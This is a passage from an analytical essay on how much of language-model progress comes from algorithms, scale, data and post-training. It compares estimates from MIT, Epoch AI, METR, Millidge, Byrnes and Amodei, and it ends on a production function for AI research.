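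$$M(C) = \frac{C\,\big(L_K(C) - 1.69\big)^{6.5}}{5.4 \times 10^{19}}$$

where 1.69 is the loss floor in that formula. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for 2023, a Kaplan-style model ends up 0.53 above the floor, and a Chinchilla-style model gets there with 3.7 times less compute. At $10^{19}$ FLOP the two rules give nearly the same result. By $10^{20}$ the gain is about 1.2-fold, and at $10^{25}$ it would be about 46-fold.

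Kaplan's mistake therefore made very little difference at the size of his experiments, and it made a large difference only because developers kept scaling up. The calculation assumes that they would have continued to follow his rule exactly, but real developers may have departed from it in either direction.

### The 3,360-fold reconstruction

Multiplying the pieces gives the gain over an LSTM at 2023 levels of compute.

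| Source of the gain | Factor at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | Share of the gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer under Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total gain on a log scale. The total averages about 2.1-fold a year over 11 years, compared with 2.8-fold for the eight-month halving time of Ho and colleagues. It is 6.5 times smaller than their 22,000-fold gain, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small improvements they did not test, or an error in the fitted exponents.

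If these numbers are right, much of the original mystery is gone. The transformer was a real discovery, but most of its measured value appeared years later, when developers used it to train much larger models. The reconstruction is still an extrapolation, though. According to the published fits, an LSTM would need roughly $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match a 2017-style transformer trained under the Chinchilla rule with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and nobody has trained an LSTM with anywhere near that much compute.

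### Reference dependence

When gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference recipe. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year using the same recipe. Measured against an LSTM, the compute-efficiency gain grows by 63 percent a year, because the LSTM becomes relatively less efficient as models get bigger. The fitted exponents give that rate if training compute grows about 3.5-fold a year. The gain over a dense transformer, in which every token passes through all the weights, stays at 2-fold, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

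Both measurements are correct, but a current developer can learn whether the recipe is getting better only from the comparison with the dense transformer. A trend that a forecaster fits to gains over an old recipe could hold for another decade even if nobody improves on today's recipe.

Developers working at larger scale also benefit more. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better recipes have improved efficiency perhaps 20-fold for a developer working at $10^{16}$ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years. For the largest developers, the improvement was in the thousands.

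The zero in the dense comparison depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models have a constant 2-fold advantage. Forethought disputes this, citing two scaling studies in which the advantage grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP in one and 20-fold at $10^{20}$ in the other. These estimates differ widely, but either would turn the flat line into a rising one. Using 7-fold instead of 2-fold in the reconstruction would also shrink the remaining gap from 6.5-fold to less than 2-fold. This would strengthen the case for scale-dependent ideas, but there would be three important ideas.

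### How far the extrapolation holds

The experiments stop at around $10^{17}$ FLOP, but the headline figure applies at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, about five orders of magnitude higher. The power laws fit the experiments very well, with confidence intervals of only about ±0.001 on the exponents. Those intervals measure scatter around the fitted line and don't show whether it stays straight beyond the experimental range.

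Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if the difference between the exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller. When they kept the LSTM's measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed and changed only the slope, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the exponent and let the whole curve move, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but that version contradicts their measurements at small scale. The narrower range is therefore more useful, and it includes the 22,000-fold estimate, so the 6.5-fold gap may not need an explanation. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variant.

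The LSTM's scaling exponent is the weakest part of the evidence. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost none learning how to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that a much wider search for good settings at every size might improve the exponent. Similarly, many researchers thought plain gradient descent unsuitable for transformers until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues did test some alternatives. A two-layer LSTM did worse at every size, and dropout, which older LSTM recipes relied on, raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. Their LSTM baseline also benefits from AdamW, an optimizer that did not exist in 2012.

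A redesigned LSTM does much better. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared xLSTM, a modern recurrent network, with transformers built like Meta's Llama 2. Their 672 training runs each used between $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ and $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a range that includes the 2023 level. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget. Several of the researchers work for NXAI, which develops xLSTM, so they had a stake in the result, but they trained both families with the same data and procedure.

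This makes it doubtful that recurrence itself causes the poor slope, though it does not refute the 352-fold figure, which concerns the LSTM that a developer could have used in 2012. The xLSTM alternates its recurrent layers with the same kind of feed-forward layers as a transformer, and it can process a passage in parallel during training. Some of the gain that the reconstruction attributes to the transformer may come from features that any later network could have adopted.

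The transformer's advantage per operation may also differ between the two settings just because the passage lengths differ. The computation needed for attention, the transformer's method of relating each token to the ones before it, grows with the square of the passage length, while the recurrent network's computation grows in proportion to the length. Beck and colleagues mostly used passages of 8,192 tokens, where attention takes up a good part of the computation. The MIT experiments used passages of 128 tokens, where attention needs little computation.

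Data is the other large unknown, because Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on one dataset. In a comparison they cite, most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three. They note that better data might change the slope as well as the level.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had drawn a similar distinction some months earlier in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at low compute but helps a lot at high compute, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at both. They wanted to know whether limits on access to chips would stop progress in recipes.

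They estimated from published results that the transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain, mixture-of-experts 7- to 11-fold, and sparse attention, which relates each token to only some of the earlier ones, 4.8- to 7-fold. They classed all three as compute-dependent. The compute-independent gains were smaller, at about 1.7-fold each for rotary word-order encoding and layer normalization. The transformer estimate comes from translation, where the base transformer matched the best older English-to-French system using $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP instead of $7.7 \times 10^{19}$.

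Then they tested some of these changes by training small GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million weights.

| Change | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (a memory-saving variant) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and faster attention code together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

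Sanderson and colleagues read this as support for their two categories. The attention variants did change in the predicted direction, from harmful to nearly neutral, but the other rows fit less well. A compute-independent gain should stay about the same as the model grows, but the combined gain fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. If that trend continued, these changes would help very little in a large model.

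There is little evidence either way. The two sizes differ by a factor of about two, and each run stopped after 50,000 steps, whereas a full-size model needs about 600,000. The table also lists a gain of 0.96 for sparse attention at the larger size, but its loss was 3.42 and the baseline's was 3.54, which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's definition. The correct number might support the paper's case better.

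### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest among hobbyists and researchers, provides a check that needs no extrapolation. Contestants train a small language model, which started at 124 million weights, to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can. Everyone uses the same text and hardware (eight Nvidia H100 chips), so neither better data nor more compute can inflate the gain. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

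Two analyses that METR cites, by Parker Whitfill and by Hans Gundlach, start the clock in 2019, with the original GPT-2. Both find that the number of operations needed has fallen by about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Since 2024 almost the whole speedup has come from using fewer operations, and running the chips more efficiently has added only about 1.1-fold. Before 2024 that kind of improvement seems to have mattered more, although the two disagree about how much. Whitfill's figure for the speedup since 2019 on fixed hardware is close to the 700-fold that Cunningham and colleagues report, while Gundlach finds that the cost fell about 75-fold. (Andrej Karpathy's estimate of a 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, which Willison (2026) quotes, also includes cheaper chips and different data.)

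The annual rate of progress depends heavily on the starting date. A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but the contestants began with a 2019 design and could apply years of published research at once. METR attributes 6.7-fold of the speedup to existing ideas that contestants used unchanged, 3.0-fold to ideas they adapted and 1.6-fold to ideas they invented. Spreading the gain over seven years is fairer to the researchers who first had the ideas.

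A rate of 1.6-fold a year is well below the 2.8-fold of Ho and colleagues, as one would expect if much of the measured progress depends on scale. It also fits fairly well with Forethought's calculation from the first version of the MIT study. There, efficiency rises 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if compute grows as it did, doubling every 7 months. If compute stays at $10^{18}$ FLOP, efficiency rises 155-fold, doubling every 13 months.

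The agreement is partly accidental, because most of the 155-fold gain is the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and GPT-2 was already a transformer. A better comparison leaves that switch out. At 1.6-fold a year, recipes would have improved 6.6-fold between 2019 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found only 2.6-fold from all the changes whose gain doesn't grow with scale. Either they missed some small improvements, or some of the contestants' tricks work only for a model of this size. METR warns about such tricks, but at least one idea transferred to larger models. A contestant invented the Muon optimizer for the speedrun, and the developers of the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it.

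### What this does to researchers' credit

If most of the gain depends on scale, the steady eight-month halving time doesn't show that researchers were finding good ideas at a steady rate. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 91-fold at 2017 levels of compute and 352-fold at 2023 levels. Developers got that extra factor of 3.9 by using more compute, without having to invent anything. In that case, two ideas within five years explain what looks like continuous progress on a graph.

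Without the transformer, developers would have put the same money into LSTMs and got much less for it, so the credit doesn't necessarily belong to compute. The extra factor of 3.9 is an interaction between the idea and the budget, and no experiment can divide it between them. The case that Ho and colleagues' estimate overstates researchers' contribution is strongest for the years after an important idea, when the idea's measured value keeps rising although its inventors have moved on.

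More compute may also make good ideas easier to find. Small trials can miss an idea whose gains grow with scale, but Forethought argues that large trials make it obvious. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly implemented one would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold, and its inventor would need little judgement to notice. On this view, some of what people call research taste is just access to large experiments. But the researchers who backed the transformer early did so when its advantage was still modest, and a head start of a few years was very valuable to their employers.

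Progress in the speedrun follows labour much more closely. Contributions that METR rates as shallow or moderate, such as switching to a newly released library, supplied about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. In a later note, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contestants and estimated that each further 1 percent of speed takes around 16 hours of work, which costs $2,400. The effort behind each record has stayed roughly constant since January 2025. At that rate, the whole 31-fold speedup would take about 340 steps of 1 percent and about 5,500 hours, which is less than three years of one person's work.

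That is a small amount of work for a large gain, even allowing for the uncertainty that METR stresses and for unrecorded failed attempts. But most of the borrowed ideas came from other people's research, and the hours don't include the work that went into it.

### The deciding experiment

The dispute is mainly about one slope, which a controlled experiment of the kind Whitfill recommends could measure. Researchers would train a 2012-style LSTM, a 2017-style transformer and a 2023 recipe with $10^{17}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP of training compute, putting the same effort into tuning each recipe at several sizes. Some runs would compare Kaplan's rule directly with the Chinchilla rule at $10^{20}$ FLOP and above, where the calculated gain starts to appear. Repeating some of the runs with longer passages and with an older dataset would show whether the slopes depend on passage length or dataset.

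A programme of this size is feasible. Beck and colleagues' 672 runs used $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in total and covered most of the range, but included no old-style LSTM or 2017-style transformer.

For the largest runs, the published fits predict that an LSTM trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP should only match a 2017-style transformer trained with about $5 \times 10^{19}$, if both use the Chinchilla rule. If a properly tuned LSTM had the same slope as the transformer, it would match a transformer trained with about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, nearly 30 times as much. The total gain since 2012 would then be closer to 20-fold than to 3,360-fold, and most of the 22,000-fold would have to come from somewhere else, with better data as the obvious candidate.

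## Whether better data and post-training explain the gains

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text and stopped before post-training, so their experiments could not measure the effects of better data or post-training. Developers have changed both a great deal. Some researchers think better data is the largest part of what people call algorithmic progress.

### Millidge's argument

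In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues for splitting AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. He objects to using only compute and algorithms because "algorithms" then means everything that compute doesn't explain. He thinks recent years have brought few major advances that were truly algorithmic. The main one, in his view, is reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. He thinks most of the others, such as the Muon optimizer, matter far less than better data.

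Millidge's best example compares two open model families. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs much better. Millidge says Llama 2 would need many orders of magnitude more compute to catch up, even with unlimited data of the kind it was trained on. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, which occasionally contained mathematics or code. Qwen3 also learned from vast amounts of synthetic (machine-generated) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure web content, such as forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge.

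Developers also pay people to write data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell training data, each had around $1 billion in revenue, and Millidge believes most of it came from large AI developers. Doctors, PhDs and other experts write questions with worked answers, and engineers build practice environments for reinforcement learning, such as close copies of the Airbnb and Amazon websites. If this data and these environments account for much of the gain, then part of the residual attributed to AI researchers comes from people who don't work on training algorithms.

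Millidge presents no measurements and calls his case "theoretically just vibes". His argument also fits some estimates better than others. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict a few fixed texts, and practice on exam-style questions helps little with that. Scher based his catch-up estimate on benchmark scores, which should reflect the full effect of that practice.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho also credits better data, but he isn't sure it accounts for the full size of the gains, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. However, he notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than ideas whose value grows with scale.

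### Seven years of designs and datasets

As a simple test, Millidge proposed training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe with the same compute on both 2022 and 2025 data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a small experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one published model design (the architecture, optimizer and settings) and one public dataset, then trained combinations of these with $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP.

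The designs ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a far larger part of the web, from which a trained filter picked the pages most likely to improve a model. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so the experimenters scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

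At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the six years and better designs gave 3.7-fold. If the two were independent, together they would give a 44-fold gain, but the article reports a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold. Measured in compute, then, the two gains overlap a good deal. The article still calls them mostly independent, because a data effect plus a design effect explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores.

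The experiment supports Millidge on small models, but the result may not hold for large ones. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a lot, while a large model can learn from nearly everything. Strict filtering would also leave too little text for a large run. The experimenters didn't test synthetic or expert-written data, which are central to Millidge's argument. Most of their datasets come from the same public archive of the web, and repeatedly filtering a fixed archive can only improve the data so much.

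Which data is better also depends on the benchmark. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The experimenters expect that a coding benchmark would have given very different results.

### Distillation and borrowed compute

Some of the most useful data for a small model comes from distillation, in which it (the student) is trained to imitate a larger model (the teacher). Ordinary text shows a model only which token came next. A teacher can supply a probability for every possible token, so the student also learns which alternatives were nearly as good. The teacher can also write solutions and explanations for the student to train on.

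DistilBERT, a model trained to imitate Google's language model BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer weights and 3 percent of the training compute. By the usual count, that is a gain of more than 30-fold. But DistilBERT could not have been trained without BERT, and the two training runs together used 103 percent of BERT's compute.

Suppose a teacher takes $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Its student takes $10^{24}$ FLOP and reaches a level that would otherwise take $5 \times 10^{24}$, so the measured gain is 5-fold. If the count includes the teacher, the total is $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, more than twice the amount needed to train a model of that level directly. If the developer trains ten such students from the same teacher, each one's share of the total is $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a 2.5-fold saving.

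The student's gain therefore comes partly from the compute used to train its teacher, and it can keep growing even if distillation itself doesn't improve. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) gives the example of a student with 100 billion weights distilled from an older Claude model and a student with 40 billion weights distilled from a newer one. The two might get the same scores because the second had a better teacher. Byrnes thinks this is the main reason the cost of running a model of fixed quality has been falling about 3-fold a year.

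When a small model learns from synthetic data made by a larger one, researchers have no agreed rule for counting the larger model's compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises this question but doesn't answer it. Outsiders often don't know when a developer has used this kind of training, called distillation. Anson Ho thinks distillation probably matters less for the most capable models, though he sees some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

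### Byrnes's five categories

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote his essay to explain how estimates of training efficiency could be so high when designs have changed so little. He says he wrote it quickly and has never trained a language model. He divides algorithmic progress into five categories.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | architecture, optimizer, tokenizer | the transformer, then perhaps 10-fold since 2018 |
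| Longer context | forms of attention that need less memory | very important, but not quantified |
| Optimizations | software that uses particular chips better, lower-precision arithmetic | perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | expert-written and synthetic data, distillation, filtering | large, but mostly not quantified |
| Changes that are not about efficiency | training on human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | none |

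His 10-fold estimate excludes the transformer and the switch to the Chinchilla rule. It combines about 3-fold from mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5-fold from five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a guess of 2-fold for everything they left out. A 10-fold gain over eight years is about 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold a year for the eight-month halving time.

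The 2-fold guess may be too low. One commenter on the essay's first version listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and credited Muon alone with about a 2-fold gain. Byrnes revised the essay in response to such comments and raised his total to 10-fold, from an earlier guess of between 3- and 5-fold.

Another exchange shows how hard it is to separate data from algorithms. The commenter noted that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two later open model families on the benchmark HellaSwag with about a tenth of their compute. DeepMind had not used distillation, so the commenter took this as evidence that something other than targeted data had greatly improved compute efficiency. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, which might explain the result.

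### Amodei's estimate of fourfold a year

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives a much higher rate in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), where he guesses that it is now perhaps 4-fold a year. He cites the 2020 estimate by Hernandez and Brown, which is equivalent to 1.68-fold a year. He also writes that AI companies regularly find what he calls compute multipliers, many worth about 1.2-fold, some about 2-fold, and a few about 10-fold.

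If that rate had held for seven years, it would have compounded to a gain of about 16,000-fold. Commenters told Byrnes that Amodei was describing the current rate, which may be faster than earlier ones. Byrnes doubted that progress had sped up much, because the easy improvements would have come first. He still reads Amodei as claiming a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, since three 10-fold multipliers alone would give 1,000-fold.

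Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60 percent of peak speed. It buys more chips, and the connections between them become a bottleneck that cuts the speed to 40 percent. Engineers then get it back to 60 percent. The company might record a 1.5-fold multiplier, although each chip does no more than before. Multiplying that 1.5 by the growth in compute would count the same improvement twice. A similar problem arises when engineers adapt the training software to new chips that run low-precision arithmetic faster, because the lower cost also appears in the chip's price per operation.

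The published figures on utilization, the share of peak speed that a training run achieves, are consistent with this. A commenter collected them for several large systems:

| Training system | Year | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (one chip) | 2019 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 39% |

The highest figure is less than twice the lowest. The commenter used these figures to criticise an earlier version of the essay, which had put gains from optimizations at up to 20-fold, and Byrnes then rewrote that part. Engineers have worked hard to keep utilization from falling as clusters grew, but that can't explain a gain in the thousands.

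A simpler possibility is that the 4-fold figure in Amodei's essay includes cheaper chips. Just before giving the figure, he says that the older estimate left out hardware and running efficiency, and he later applies the 4-fold rate to the cost of training a model. If so, and if computing power per dollar grows about 1.49-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the remaining gain is about 2.7-fold, close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The figure would then describe falling costs correctly, but forecasters who multiply it by the growth in FLOP would be counting cheaper chips twice.

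Even a 2.7-fold gain each year comes to about 1,000-fold over seven years, or 100 times Byrnes's estimate for core algorithms. Better data could explain part of the gap. Amodei's only examples of compute multipliers are better architectures and more efficient use of hardware, though one commenter had assumed that the multipliers include better data.

### Matching GPT-2 for $73

Replications of GPT-2 allow a rough check of these views, because the original model is public and the target is modest. OpenAI's 2019 training run cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, an open project for training small chatbots, matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests in January 2026 for about $73. Byrnes suggested how the roughly 600-fold saving might break down:

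| Source | Factor | Share of the saving in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Core learning algorithm | 5 | 25% |
| Optimizations | 2.5 | 14% |

Only the hardware factor comes from a published trend. The others are guesses that multiply to the right total, and Byrnes says he didn't check them in detail. He gives data a large factor because GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat used FineWeb-Edu, a carefully filtered collection of educational text. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Excluding better data as well leaves about 1.4-fold a year.

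Small adjustments still shorten training. According to nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard*, training time fell from 3.04 to 2.76 hours in one week through changes such as lower-precision arithmetic and larger batches.

Hans Gundlach, first author on the MIT study of scale-dependent innovations, doubts that better data alone explains the token savings in Karpathy's earlier replications of GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 model probably processed about 100 billion tokens, and a replication trained on FineWeb-Edu matched its HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion. For the smallest model, the saving was about 10-fold. But OpenAI had probably gone through the same text about ten times, and a model learns less from text it has already seen. GPT-2 also probably had a poor balance between weights and training tokens by the Chinchilla rule.

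Gundlach therefore guesses that better text, in the same quantity, gave only a 2- to 4-fold gain. Better text and better use of it together gave around a 10-fold gain, at least at some scales. Byrnes's factor of 8 is plausible if "data" includes the amount of text and the number of passes through it. Gundlach also warns that FineWeb-Edu may suit HellaSwag especially well, and that the number of passes could be off by a factor of three. He finds the case for data stronger on specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

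The 12-fold gain from data in Patel's article is harder to explain by repeated passes over the same text, because under the Chinchilla rule a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP needs roughly 6 to 10 billion tokens, about one pass through OpenWebText. The different benchmarks and the newer filtered dataset may explain why the gain differs from Gundlach's estimate, but nobody has tested this directly.

### Long context, stability and instruction tuning

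Some of the most useful research, such as work on long context, barely changes the compute needed to reach a given loss. A transformer generating text stores a set of numbers for every earlier token, and with long texts these can fill the chip's memory. In 2019 researchers found a way to store much less, with some drop in quality, and later designs recovered most of that quality. Another technique, YaRN, extended a model trained on 4,000-token passages to handle 128,000 tokens after only 2,000 more training steps. Tests on short passages would show almost no gain from any of this work.

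Training stability poses a similar problem. As runs get larger, the weight adjustments can suddenly become huge and ruin the model. If an old recipe fails this way at the larger scale, there is no loss to compare with the new recipe's. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* concludes that better designs may have been valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, so it warns against reading its 3.7-fold figure as the full value of model research. Even in the paper's small-scale experiments, its version of GPT-3 became unstable on the Pile.

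After its main training run, a language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In instruction tuning, developers then train it on examples of requests with good answers, and often on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Byrnes puts this outside the efficiency measures. One commenter disagreed because a small model with this training can match a larger one without it on benchmarks, which can be converted into an efficiency gain.

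Researchers have made such conversions, though only roughly. Epoch AI's survey lists a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that individual post-training techniques were usually worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. It also lists an informal figure of 3-fold a year from Anthropic, given without reasoning.

Anson Ho suspects that training on human feedback and training for reasoning would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, although both matter a great deal for larger models. If so, the gains from these methods partly reflect the compute that made larger models possible. The gains also depend on data, since reinforcement learning needs suitable problems to train on, and those problems would have been of little use before the method existed.

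### What reasoning models are worth

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long chain of text before it answers. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated how much more pre-training compute (compute for the main training run) GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to match o1.

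The estimate comes from fitting an S-shaped curve that relates pre-training compute to benchmark scores for models from the same family, such as OpenAI's GPT series. The reasoning model's gain is the compute at which the curve reaches its score, divided by the compute of the ordinary model. Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 1 to the log-odds of the score, and the ordinary model scores 50 percent. The gain is then 10-fold for a reasoning model that scores 73 percent, 100-fold at 88 percent and about 1,000-fold at 95 percent, so a few points near the top can change the result tenfold.

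On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about 9-fold. Across three mathematics and science benchmarks and several pairs of models, estimates ranged from 1- to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10-fold. Ho and Berg think this may be larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on these benchmarks.

Some of the gain comes from compute spent when the model answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate this effect from that of reasoning training. On a log scale, they attributed about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to the extra thinking, which made the output 10 to 20 times longer. Their estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

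The gain also varies by task. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10 percent of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked, and very little on guessing where a photograph was taken. Reasoning training works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and such tasks are unusually common in benchmarks.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 suggests that a developer can also raise the frontier this way. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model on which Mertens and colleagues' case for compute mostly rests. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding. In that comparison, compute contributes a negative amount and the recipe explains more than the whole improvement.

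Epoch AI illustrates why this made sense for OpenAI. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. A model like GPT-4.5 might cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance, cutting the total about 9-fold, from $202 million to $22 million. These are round numbers for illustration, and the 10-fold saving on pre-training comes from Ho and Berg's uncertain estimates.

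OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data. Competition probably added to the pressure. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

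Part of this gain can't be repeated. Tripling a $2 million post-training budget adds little to the total cost, but tripling a $200 million budget would be expensive. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing 10-fold every four months, and at that rate it would soon take up most of the budget. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start growing again. It also notes that OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the cheaper final run followed more spending on experiments.

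### When the old recipe can't reach the new level

Ho and Berg's method works only if some amount of compute would let the older recipe match the new one, and sometimes no amount would. The same limit applies to the definition of effective compute that Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* quotes from Epoch AI's researchers.

Suppose scores under an old recipe level off at 70 percent however much compute a developer uses, because the training data doesn't teach the rest. Let the old model score 35 percent, and let each tenfold increase in compute add 1 to the log-odds of its score as a fraction of that 70 percent limit. A new model with the same compute as the old one then has these gains:

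| Score of the new model | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 62 |
| 69% | about 17,000 |
| 69.9% | about 3.6 million |
| 70% or more | undefined |

The last ten points before the limit would look like an enormous acceleration in algorithmic progress. Erdil and Besiroglu saw something similar in image models, where the estimated halving time fell to 0.7 months at 88 percent accuracy. A researcher who instead fits a curve that rises to 100 percent will always get a finite number, but only by assuming that the old recipe has no limit.

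Limited data causes a similar problem. Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of training text should grow with roughly the square root of compute, so 10,000 times as much compute calls for about 100 times as much text. Ho and Berg warn that when the gain is very large, the implied training run may be "a purely fictional hypothetical", because there isn't enough text for it. A developer could add synthetic text, but that would change the recipe.

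A model built with the old recipe would lack some abilities however much compute was used to train it. A model that accepts only text can't describe a photograph, and a model that can read only 1,000 tokens at a time can't compare the first and last chapters of a long book. On such tasks, the gain from adding images or longer context can't be expressed as an equivalent increase in training compute.

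Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing what two recipes achieve with the same compute, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did alongside their other estimates. This gives a difference in capability. To convert that difference into effective compute, a forecaster still has to estimate how well the old recipe would have done with more compute.

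## How much of the recipe search is done by people, by compute and by AI

The usual measures of algorithmic progress don't count the resources a developer used to find a new recipe. These include staff, compute for experiments and, since about 2025, the work of AI systems. Even a perfectly measured gain therefore has several causes, and estimating the researchers' share requires some account of how these inputs combine.

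### A production function for research

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into an output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write one for AI research, where the output is the speed at which recipes improve:

$$\dot A = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}, \qquad F(K,L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

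Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $\dot A$ is its rate of increase. $K$ is the compute used for research, $L$ is research labour, and $F$ combines the two into research effort. The exponent $\phi$ describes whether past improvements make the next ones easier or harder to find, and $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for people duplicating each other's work. The constant $\theta$ sets the overall scale, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of compute.

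The most important parameter here is $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution. When $\sigma$ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so a company short of one can use more of the other instead. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research effort. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a fixed amount of compute, adding researchers multiplies research effort as follows.

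| Elasticity $\sigma$ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

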